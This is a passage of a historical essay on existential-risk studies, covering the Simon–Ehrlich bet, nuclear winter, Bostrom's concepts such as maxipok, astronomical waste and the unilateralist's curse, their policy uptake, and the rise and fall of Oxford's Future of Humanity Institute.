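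Famines in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia killed a few million people at most in the 1970s, about a hundredth of the number The Population Bomb had forecast, and war and government policy caused much of that loss. Farmers in Asia had begun planting new high-yielding wheat and rice, and India was growing enough grain for itself by the end of the decade. The growth rate of the world's population peaked at about the time the book came out. Paul and Anne Ehrlich later wrote that they had offered scenarios, not predictions, and that they had underestimated the new crops. The book does contain scenarios, but it opens with a plain forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

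The economist Julian Simon argued instead that scarcity raises prices, and that high prices lead people to look for new deposits and substitutes, so resources become cheaper in the long run. In 1980 he offered to bet on any raw material over any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and the physicists John Holdren and John Harte accepted. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the $1,000 basket cost more after ten years, allowing for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him.

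The world gained about 800 million people over the decade, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket had lost more than half its value. Simon offered to bet again for larger stakes. Ehrlich declined, and later proposed a bet on fifteen trends such as temperature, fertile soil per person and rainforest area. Simon turned that down because he wanted to bet on human welfare rather than the state of the environment.

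Simon had been lucky with the dates. Commodity prices were high in 1980 after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and a deep recession followed. The tin price also crashed in 1985 when an international cartel ran out of money. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found that Ehrlich's side would have won the same bet in more than half of the other ten-year periods since 1900. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

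So the famous result is poor evidence that resources always get cheaper. The reruns don't support Ehrlich's larger argument either. Metal prices can rise because a booming economy uses more metal, as they did in the 2000s, when China was building rapidly and people were on average getting richer and better fed. Ehrlich could therefore have won the bet and still been wrong about famine.

### Nuclear winter

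Ehrlich soon joined a campaign based on much better physics. In the early 1980s several atmospheric scientists realised that burning cities might do more harm in a nuclear war than radioactive fallout. Smoke would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, much as dust from the dinosaur-killing asteroid was thought to have done. Crops would then fail far from any explosion. Richard Turco, one of the scientists, named the effect "nuclear winter".

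Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published their calculations in *Science* on 23 December 1983. They estimated how much smoke and dust various nuclear wars would produce, how long it would stay in the air and how much sunlight would reach the ground. They calculated that a war of several thousand megatons would lower temperatures in the interior of continents to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons could have severe effects if the bombs set fire to enough cities. But their climate model was a single vertical column of air over dry land. It had no winds to spread heat, no seasons and no oceans, which cool slowly and would keep nearby land warmer.

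Sagan was by then one of the most famous scientists in America, thanks to his television series *Cosmos*. On 30 October, almost eight weeks before the paper appeared, he told readers of the Sunday magazine *Parade* that there was "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". He and Ehrlich then held a two-day public conference and turned it into a book, *The Cold and the Dark* (1984). About a hundred scientists had examined a draft of the paper at a closed meeting that spring, but most researchers first heard of the work through the press and could not yet check it. Beard and Bronson say this caused more controversy than the primitive model did.

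The timing did more damage because the first results were too severe. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, reported that a three-dimensional model with winds and oceans produced much milder cooling, which people began to call "nuclear autumn". They still expected many people to starve, because crops can fail after a drop of only a few degrees, but they judged human extinction extremely unlikely. In 1990 the five scientists behind the original study also lowered their temperature estimates. These were ordinary scientific corrections that left the basic mechanism intact, but they looked like a retreat to people who had read about extinction in *Parade*.

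Sagan damaged his credibility further in 1991. As Iraqi forces prepared to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, he warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of Asia. The smoke darkened the sky over the Gulf but mostly stayed low, and its effects were regional. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes. Oil wells burn differently from cities, so the episode was not a direct test of nuclear winter, although opponents treated it as one.

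Beard and Bronson suggest that scientists' concern about existential risk may have influenced world policy most directly in the case of nuclear winter. They say the campaign helped to build opposition to Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, inspired a Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1985, and kept both sides negotiating towards START, the treaty that cut long-range weapons. Their best evidence, which Beard and Torres also rely on, is Mikhail Gorbachev's remark to Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been "a major influence".

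It shows that Gorbachev knew of Sagan and thought him worth praising, but not what the Soviet leadership would have done otherwise. Gorbachev had strong reasons to want fewer weapons, including a failing economy and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The American government's conclusion was nearly the opposite of Sagan's. In a 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible and argued that the danger made deterrence and the missile shield more necessary.

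## The concepts that defined the field, and who adopted them

Carl Sagan and *The Limits to Growth* each warned about one kind of disaster, but a few writers tried to cover them all. Isaac Asimov surveyed the possibilities for general readers in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), and the philosopher John Leslie did so in *The End of the World* (1996), which discussed the ethics of human extinction as well as the science.

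Leslie also defended the "doomsday argument", an attempt to estimate humanity's prospects without any facts about bombs or viruses. Roughly 60 to 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose that history will end after either 200 billion or 100 trillion people have lived, and that anyone alive today is a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Being about the hundred-billionth person is then 500 times as likely in the short history as in the long one. By Bayes's rule, someone who initially gave the short history a 1% chance should raise it to about 83%.

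Critics deny that people are entitled to treat themselves as a random draw, or ask which group the draw is from. Bostrom thought the reasoning might be sound in theory, but that some of its conditions do not hold for humanity. According to Beard and Torres, researchers in the field widely accept such arguments, but outsiders generally do not.

### Bostrom's 2002 paper

Bostrom cited Leslie's book for fuller discussion of several of his own scenarios, but his paper came from a different circle. He first gave it as a talk in April 2001 at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular nanotechnology. In a note to the institute's readers, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he suggested that the written version might grow into an institute white paper. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*, published the paper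 in March 2002.

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He called harm "terminal" if it destroys its victims or cripples them for good. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. He argued that existential risks have enough in common to form one subject, even though asteroid specialists and virologists share almost no science. Nobody can learn to manage these risks by trial and error, because humanity would not recover from the first error. People have no instincts or institutions shaped by surviving them. Any country that pays to reduce them also protects everyone else, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others.

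His definition counted lost potential as well as extinction, so he divided existential disasters into four types, whose names partly echo T. S. Eliot's line that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper". In these definitions, "posthuman" describes people whom technology has given far greater abilities and much longer lives. An "upload" is a human mind copied onto a computer.

| Type | What happens | Example from the 2002 paper | Nearest class in Bostrom's 2013 scheme |
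|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | Someone releases self-replicating nanorobots | Human extinction |
| Crunch | People survive but never become posthuman | A world government stops technological progress for good | Permanent stagnation |
| Shriek | A posthuman world realises very little of what was possible and desirable | One upload gains power and arranges the world to suit itself | Flawed realisation |
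| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends resources on anything unproductive | Flawed realisation or subsequent ruination |

In 2002, Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. Few people outside transhumanist circles would have produced the same list at the time. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and third the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that someone will switch off. Badly programmed superintelligence and engineered viruses came next, and runaway global warming came last.

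Bostrom's transhumanism shapes his definition as well as his examples. If people lived in peace and good health for a billion years with roughly today's technology, his definition would count that as an existential disaster, a crunch he called "technological arrest". He accepted this, and argued that technology therefore could not be blamed for existential risk, since without it humanity would be certain to suffer such a disaster. The argument follows from the definition, but it will persuade only readers who already think humanity ought to achieve a posthuman future. Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp later objected that such assumptions tied the field to values most people do not hold.

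The paper ended with a rule of thumb that Bostrom called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any that avoids existential disaster. If one policy gives a 90% chance of an okay outcome and makes everybody richer, while another gives a 91% chance and makes nobody richer, maxipok favours the second. It differs from "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will always remain, so the worst case is always extinction, and maximin would imply that people should enjoy themselves while they can.

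Maxipok treats all okay outcomes alike, though some might be dreadful. Beard and Torres describe a later group of effective altruists, associated with the Foundational Research Institute, who worried about "s-risks", futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. A technologically advanced civilisation could spread through space and contain a great deal of happiness but even more misery. Bostrom could classify the worst of these futures as "shrieks", but maxipok would then depend on a judgement about which futures are good enough.

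### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom offered maxipok with only a short argument about how much was at stake. In the 1980s, Sagan had already estimated that some 500 trillion people might be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years on Earth. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, extended the estimate to the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

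He took the supercluster to contain about 10¹³ stars, and supposed that an average star could support about 10¹⁰ people:

10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people per star = 10²³ people

This is the number alive at any one time. If each person lives for about a century, it is also the number of lives per century. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so humanity loses more than 10¹³ possible lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster.

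A larger estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. If one star could power 10⁴² operations a second, and running a mind takes 10¹⁷, the same stars could support 10³⁸ minds. Bostrom did not insist on either estimate, because his argument required only that the cautious one be enormous.

Bostrom concluded that safety takes priority over speed, even though the argument so far seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. His reason was that a delay loses only the years it lasts, while an existential disaster loses the whole future. If the settled future lasts *T* years, each about equally valuable, then raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × *T* years of that future. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if *T* is just one billion, the gain is 10 million years. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of 10 million years in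 return for one percentage point less risk, and any delay that people today could cause would last only years or decades.

According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the effective altruists' online reference work, people usually use the phrase to mean the value lost if humanity never expands into space, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost if it expands late.

### What the argument assumes

The argument requires that creating an extra happy person makes the world better, that a second happy life adds as much as the first, that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, and that most future lives will be worth living. These are the commitments of total utilitarianism, and many philosophers reject at least one of them. Jan Narveson, who was sympathetic to utilitarianism, held that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. James Lenman argued that it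 hardly matters when humanity dies out, as long as it is not too soon.

Bostrom also considered the "person-affecting" view, which gives weight only to people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, the loss from sudden extinction would be an average of perhaps 40 years of life for each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He thought this would be a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty or disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not outrank everything else, and the best use of someone's time or money would depend on where they could do the most good.

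Bostrom then tried to recover part of his conclusion. He argued that medicine might advance so quickly that some people now alive would live to enjoy the settled universe, and he thought it rash to put the chance below 1%. If so, people alive today have an astronomical amount to lose too. But they would also lose it by dying of old age, so someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed. So even on Bostrom's assumptions, safety no longer has overriding priority if one rejects the value of extra lives.

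Bostrom also said that the conclusion could survive "some degree" of time-discounting, which means giving future benefits less weight. If the yearly rate is constant, it would have to be tiny. At 1% a year, a life lived 10,000 years from now counts for less than 10⁻⁴³ of a life today, so even 10³⁸ such lives would count for less than one present life. Utilitarians generally think it wrong to discount people's welfare merely because of its date, so this troubles them less than it would an economist.

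Some critics accept all these premises but distrust multiplying a tiny probability by a huge value. In the thought experiment known as "Pascal's mugging", a stranger demands money and promises to create an immense amount of happiness in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promise is large enough, its value multiplied by the tiny chance of honesty still exceeds the value of the money, so the method implies that the victim should pay. Many people conclude that the method is flawed.

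Even if the method is right, a practical problem remains. The method implies that a minute reduction in existential risk is worth a great deal, but also that a minute increase does terrible damage. Someone who wants to reduce the risk therefore needs good reason to think that a project won't raise it instead, and the large numbers don't provide that reason.

### The 2008 book and the 2013 paper

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), introduced people to the subject without relying on this arithmetic. Its 25 authors included an American judge, a specialist from the insurance market Lloyd's of London and a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis. After chapters on method and the psychology of bias, the book covers three groups of risks: those from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts.

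The case for studying these risks together was now mostly practical. The Future of Humanity Institute explained on its web page for *Global Catastrophic Risks* that asteroid impacts, very large eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and other particles into the atmosphere, so the same climate research applies to each. Much of the harm from a pandemic or a nuclear attack by terrorists might come from the social breakdown that followed. Someone also has to compare the risks, because money and attention are limited.

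Richard Posner, a judge, used ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which assigns human survival a dollar value. He found that society was spending far too little on prevention, even under weak assumptions about that value. His conclusion does not depend on any of the moral premises in "Astronomical Waste."

The contributors disagreed about which dangers belonged in the book. The contributor on climate thought that climate change was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe any time soon, and the chapter on high-energy physics experiments found no credible risk in them. Baum, who thought a field was emerging, regretted that the book had no chapter on biodiversity. He welcomed the chapters on AI and nanotechnology because those subjects lacked strong institutional support. The Future of Humanity Institute held a conference the same month, July 2008, and polled participants on the chance of human extinction.

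Bostrom and Ćirković also changed the definition of an existential risk. In the 2002 paper, the widest scope was "global". Torres (2015) notes in *A New Typology of Risks* that their book instead required a risk to be "transgenerational", meaning it also affects people not yet born. The new definition makes it clearer why a disaster that harms everyone alive might still not be existential.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) dropped most of the earlier transhumanist vocabulary. Bostrom replaced the goal of "posthumanity" with "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest levels achievable. The "bang" became human extinction and the "crunch" became permanent stagnation. Futures in which humanity reaches maturity in a badly flawed way became "flawed realisation", and those in which it starts well but later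 loses everything became "subsequent ruination". The goal was still highly technological, but it was easier to discuss in a policy journal.

The new paper also contained a calculation that did not assume space travel. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ more lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, therefore saves 100 million lives on average. This answers the complaint that the argument relies on science fiction. The objections about creating extra people and about tiny probabilities still apply, and Bostrom admitted in a note that the puzzles about very small chances were unsolved.

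Bostrom also looked for support outside utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Adams regarded the future of humanity as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty, and extinction would end it. People might also have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. And if nobody yet knows what a good future would be like, that is a reason to keep humanity's options open until someone does. Bostrom acknowledged that these views might give existential risk much less priority than utilitarianism does. They make his conclusion acceptable to more people but also weaker, since they may show only that reducing existential risk is important, not that it is more important than everything else.

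In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed another definition, under which an existential catastrophe is any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. They were thinking of a worldwide tyranny that eventually falls. Bostrom's definition doesn't count this as an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovers. But when the tyrants take power, nobody can know that they will fall, so the expected value of the future drops sharply. The new definition counts that loss, but it makes the term depend on what people could reasonably expect at the time.

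### Concepts for managing dangerous knowledge

The 2002 paper also introduced "differential technological development", the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Bostrom doubted that governments could permanently ban anything with a large market, but he thought they could influence the order in which inventions arrive. In biology, this would mean developing vaccines, drugs and sensors before new means of attack. The policy is hard to apply when the same research can both create a danger and protect against it, and people can disagree about which technologies are protective. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early because it could help with the other risks. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* focused much more on its dangers.

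An "information hazard" is a risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help somebody cause it. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguished several forms. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a data hazard. The idea that such a virus is possible can also be a hazard, since a capable person may work out the rest. Even repeating published facts can be dangerous if it shows an attacker which of many possible weapons is worth pursuing.

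Bostrom's 2002 paper described a real example. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half the vaccinated ones. They published the work openly, and other scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. Publication warned people who might prepare defences, but it also informed people who might misuse the result. Bostrom's catalogue names the two kinds of harm but does not try to weigh them against the benefits of openness.

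The catalogue also included a hazard for the field itself. Able researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because working on it makes them look foolish, which leaves it to the cranks. He also accepted that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good if someone had a dangerous idea and could not resist sharing it.

The "anthropic shadow" is a gap in the evidence about past disasters. Ćirković, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, another Oxford researcher, named it in 2010. If 900 of a thousand Earth-like planets suffered a catastrophe that prevented intelligent life from evolving, observers on the other hundred would find no such catastrophe in their planets' histories and might wrongly conclude that it is rare. People on Earth could be in the same position. The effect is greatest for disasters that would have left nobody to study them. For asteroids, the craters on the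 Moon are a partial check, because most impacts there would not have affected human evolution.

The size of the effect is disputed. Survival is also more likely if the danger is low, so a history without catastrophe still seems to be some evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on which group of observers a person should reason as a member of, which is also a problem for the doomsday argument.

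The "unilateralist's curse" concerns well-meaning people who can each act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that if each follows their own judgement, somebody will act more often than is good for the group. Suppose that 20 laboratories have each discovered how to make a virus more deadly, and that publishing would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 5% chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. So the chance that at least one publishes is:

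1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

With five laboratories it would be 23%. The figure rises because there are more chances for someone to be wrong and one mistake is enough, even though nobody in the larger group is more careless or less kind.

If the laboratories voted and followed the majority, the chance of a wrong decision would be less than one in a billion, provided they made their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same misleading study, they would tend to go wrong together, and a vote would protect them much less. Stefan Schubert (2022), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists other remedies, such as talking to the rest of the group before acting or deferring to its view. His examples include a country that cools the climate without asking its neighbours, and the release of rabbits in Australia.

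The same arithmetic is a reason not to give everyone a veto. If any of 20 people can block a good project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, somebody will block it 64% of the time. Deferring to the group also silences a lone dissenter who is right. A critical forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors conceded that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity.

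The principle is also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's advice of 2002, that a powerful state or coalition might have to attack a country preemptively, without waiting for general agreement, if that country refused to control a technology that could destroy the world. A government considering such an attack is in the same position as the laboratories. If several powerful governments are watching for threats, the one that most overestimates the danger is the most likely to strike.

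### Adoption outside the field

Health-security researchers adopted the vocabulary of existential-risk studies early. In 2017 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published a working definition of "global catastrophic biological risks" as sudden and extraordinary disasters, caused by biological agents, that governments and the private sector together could not control. The definition covered natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Beard and Torres say existential-risk studies had paid these risks little attention before effective altruists decided they needed more resources.

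The Johns Hopkins group adopted the word "catastrophic" and the idea of a separate class for the worst outbreaks. Its definition left out lost potential, so it would make sense to someone who cared only about people now alive. The concept led mainly to research. In a 2018 study of which microbes could cause such a disaster, the centre singled out RNA viruses that spread through the air and advised governments not to rely on lists of known threats. By 2026 specialists knew the term, but governments still mostly planned for "pandemics" and "biological threats".

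The United States put the field's terms into law in December 2022. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters sponsored, passed as part of the annual defence authorisation act. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess global catastrophic and existential risks and to repeat the assessment every ten years. It also calls for a plan to keep civilians alive after a catastrophe and an exercise to test it.

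The Act defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Congress used Bostrom's term but left out the part of his definition that covers outcomes in which people survive but their future is ruined. It adopted his proposal to treat very different dangers as one class, which was the larger change because the government had divided them among separate agencies.

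RAND, where Herman Kahn had once tabulated projected American deaths in a nuclear war, carried out the assessment for Homeland Security and published it in October 2024. Its researchers examined asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and AI. They judged that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade, because of human activity rather than any change in nature. The report applied the field's idea more fully than the law required, comparing the hazards by likelihood, consequences and quality of evidence, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had never tried to do with its Clock.

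In 2026 the RAND report was still the Act's most visible result, and it had attracted far more public notice than the civilian plan or the test exercise. The plan and the exercise would be better evidence that emergency managers had taken up the idea, because an assessment such as RAND's cannot make an agency spend money or change its plans.

The vocabulary reached the United Nations through the Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. In 2022 the office published a paper by Thomas Cernev of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which related global catastrophic risk to the UN's disaster targets. In 2023 it published a study of existential risk and rapid technological change, written with the Simon Institute, a Geneva organisation concerned with long-term governance. Sundaram and Mani, also from the Cambridge centre, wrote the office's 2025 review. People from the field or close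 to it wrote these papers, so the papers are weak evidence that UN officials had changed their thinking.

Governments themselves used the words in September 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, which opens with a warning of rising "catastrophic and existential risks". The Pact defines neither term, and diplomats had long called climate change and nuclear war existential threats without having Bostrom's paper in mind. None of these documents changed the Sendai Framework, the 2015 agreement that guides the UN's disaster work until 2030. Its targets cover deaths, economic losses and damage to basic services, but do not distinguish disasters from which humanity could never recover.

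## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

Nick Bostrom published "Existential Risks" and "Astronomical Waste" before any university had a centre for the subject. In 2003 he took up a research fellowship in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and two years later he founded the Future of Humanity Institute there. The institute began as a three-year project with four people and grew to about forty staff. It closed after nearly nineteen years, following a long quarrel with the Faculty.

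### James Martin's gift

The founding money came from James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology and then turned to writing about the future. He thought the 21st century would be "make or break" for humanity. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, at the time the largest gift in its history, for a new school of research institutes that would work across departments, later called the Oxford Martin School.

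In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a journalist's book about people who work on such dangers, Ough (2025) describes how a small part of the gift reached Bostrom. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, who shared Bostrom's interest in human enhancement, told him about Martin's plans, and Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraisers. Staff liked to say that he had won Martin over at a donors' dinner, but Bostrom says there was no single turning point and he can't remember the order of the dinners.

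The grant paid for a few people for three years. Bostrom hired three researchers, including Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and fellow Swede who belonged to the same online transhumanist group, the Extropians. Sandberg stayed at the institute until it closed and wrote its official history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), which he admits is neither complete nor unbiased. Most of the public information about the institute's budget comes from that history.

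From the start, the institute answered to two parts of the university. The Martin School supplied the money and wanted research that crossed disciplines and influenced policy. The Faculty of Philosophy administered the institute, and outside faculty members sat on the panels that appointed its staff. The arrangement caused little trouble while the institute was small.

### Work that paid the bills

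Few funders would pay for research on human extinction. Sandberg explains that they prefer subjects with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and the institute had none of these. Its first major project was therefore ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. The Oxford team studied drugs and other technology that might improve memory and thinking. They delivered the papers the grant required and used the remaining time for questions they cared about more.

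Between November 2005 and July 2007, the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. Some potential donors took the range of subjects as a sign that the institute lacked focus. A member replied that staff worked on so many subjects because unrestricted money was short and they had to "chase academic funding pots", and that it would be unfortunate if donors then held that range against them.

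Bostrom and Sandberg had been transhumanists for years, so they worked on enhancement out of interest as well as for the money. By about 2010, though, they had concluded that enhancement would matter less in the near future than catastrophic risks and AI, and the institute ended most of its work on it.

The insurance research came later and was more clearly work for a client. In 2013 the reinsurance company Amlin, which insures other insurers, began paying the institute to study a weakness in the insurance industry. Insurers use computer models to estimate their losses from hurricanes and earthquakes, and many use the same few models. If one model underestimates losses, many companies will set aside too little money for the same disaster and may fail together. The researchers produced a scoring system for this kind of risk in 2015, and another Oxford institute later took over the work. Sandberg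 considered it useful but "not a natural fit", although Ough heard that Sandberg had found it fascinating.

### Short contracts and few rules

Bostrom wanted to shield his staff from the usual demands of a university career. They did not have to teach, and as funding became less restricted they felt less pressure to publish in conventional journals. They held few planning meetings and met mostly to discuss ideas, often in a central room lined with whiteboards. Bostrom worked from the afternoon into the small hours, and colleagues seldom knocked on his door.

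Staff had very little job security. The institute usually hired people for two or three years, because Bostrom could not easily dismiss anyone at Oxford and wanted to take chances on unusual candidates. Sandberg estimated that the institute offered to extend roughly 30% of first contracts. He thought this favored people who loved the work over people who wanted a career. It must also have put off some good researchers who could not move every few years.

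This freedom affected what the staff chose to study. They looked for important questions that belonged to no existing discipline, tried to show that progress on them was possible, and hoped others would then take over the work. Many of the concepts in the previous section, such as the unilateralist's curse, came from this approach.

A paper by Sandberg, Toby Ord and the researcher Rafaela Hillerbrand is typical. Physicists had argued that particle accelerators were extremely unlikely to destroy the Earth, and the three asked how far anyone should trust a very small probability. Suppose that a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation is flawed. Suppose also that, if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The overall chance is then:

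(0.999 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.001 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is about a hundred times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Much of the effort in a safety review should therefore go into checking the argument, for instance by finding a second argument that rests on different assumptions. The point draws on physics, statistics and philosophy, so specialists in any one of these fields might not have written the paper.

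Opinions of the institute's research as a whole differ. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that much of it was of low quality and might have harmed people's understanding of global risk, because it treated AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers instead of looking at the institutions that produce them. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute thought some of its ideas about AI had become outdated, but said Bostrom had backed up his fame with serious research. Some of the work never reached outsiders. When staff listed threats to the institute in 2019, one suggested that too much research ended up in private Google documents, and ten colleagues agreed.

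### The money arrives

Until 2015, the institute's funding totaled a little over £4 million. About 60% came from the Martin School, and Amlin and private donors each gave about 20%. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) then made it much easier to raise money, particularly for research on AI.

| Period | Funder | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through the Martin School | £1.3 million | Founding grant and extensions |
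| 2012–2014 | Martin School | £1.2 million | Effects of future technology |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9 million | Shared risks in insurance |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million | Donations |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | AI safety and strategy |
| 2015 | European Research Council | €2 million | Decisions under deep uncertainty |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | General support |
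| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | Expansion |

Most of the 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute, $1.5 million, went towards a new centre for AI strategy under Bostrom, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, soon became the Future of Humanity Institute's most important funder. It gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its 2018 grant was about three times the total the institute had received before 2015, and the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

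Much of that grant remained unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to process so many appointments. The faculty later stopped the institute from hiring, even though the institute still had money to spend.

The institute grew quickly in the late 2010s. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, arrived in 2017 to start a programme on the governance of AI, which became the institute's largest team. Another team worked on biological risks. In 2018 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt launched the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to explore the field, and the institute began to fund doctoral students from across the university. Just before the Covid-19 pandemic it had around 40 staff, as well as interns and visitors, and desks filled all the available space.

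### The quarrel with the faculty

The institute and the faculty valued different things. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the faculty's "currency" was highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". The institute also grew larger than the faculty, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. It found hiring senior specialists from other disciplines nearly impossible.

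Staff complained about the pace of administration. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. The institute had needed that many emails before it could spend one small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. In 2020 a team that forecast the spread of Covid-19 received an offer of money to extend its forecasts to the whole world, but it could not expand the project because the university found it too difficult to accept a grant that would pay outside software engineers.

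The faculty had complaints too, though these are known mostly from the institute's former staff. Some researchers travelled without completing risk assessments or used Gmail instead of the university's email system. The institute once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly bill. These were small matters, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to run the institute, later wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". By all accounts, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty.

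In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and reports that the faculty sometimes negotiated exceptions. The freeze hit the institute especially hard because it relied on contracts of two or three years. People kept leaving as their contracts ended, and the institute could rarely replace them.

The institute's leaders asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give them more autonomy. According to former staff, the university reacted badly. In 2021 the institute lost its largest team when Dafoe's programme left Oxford and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The move was good for the team, which, according to Sandberg, left to escape the faculty's restrictions.

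Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. In a letter to Bostrom, which Cotton-Barratt shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff, and put his own research ahead of the relationship with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought it was well meant but said it set back the institute's dealings with the university by about a year.

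In 2021 the institute moved to Trajan House, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. By June 2022 its staff had shrunk to the 2017 level. Later that year, a fraud brought down the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism, and embarrassed people close to the movement.

### Bostrom's email

In 1996, when he was 23, Bostrom joined a discussion on the Extropians' mailing list about offensive ways of speaking. As an example of a blunt sentence he liked, he wrote that Black people were more stupid than white people, and said he thought it was true. He added that this did not mean he disliked Black people, and used a racial slur to show how he expected others to hear the sentence. By his own account, he apologised within a day.

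Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned prominent critic of the movement, found the message in the list's archive. Bostrom learned that it was about to become public and published it himself on 9 January 2023. In the accompanying apology, Bostrom (2023) called the message "idiotic and offensive". He wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care can lead to differences in cognitive ability, and that the possible role of genes was outside his expertise. Some of his staff disapproved of the apology, and one former colleague called it insensitive.

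The university told the student newspaper Cherwell that it condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and was investigating. It suspended Bostrom and forbade him to contact his colleagues. The university would discuss the institute's future only with its director, so his colleagues could not settle it without him. The investigation ended on 10 August 2023. According to extracts Bostrom has published, the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He then returned to work.

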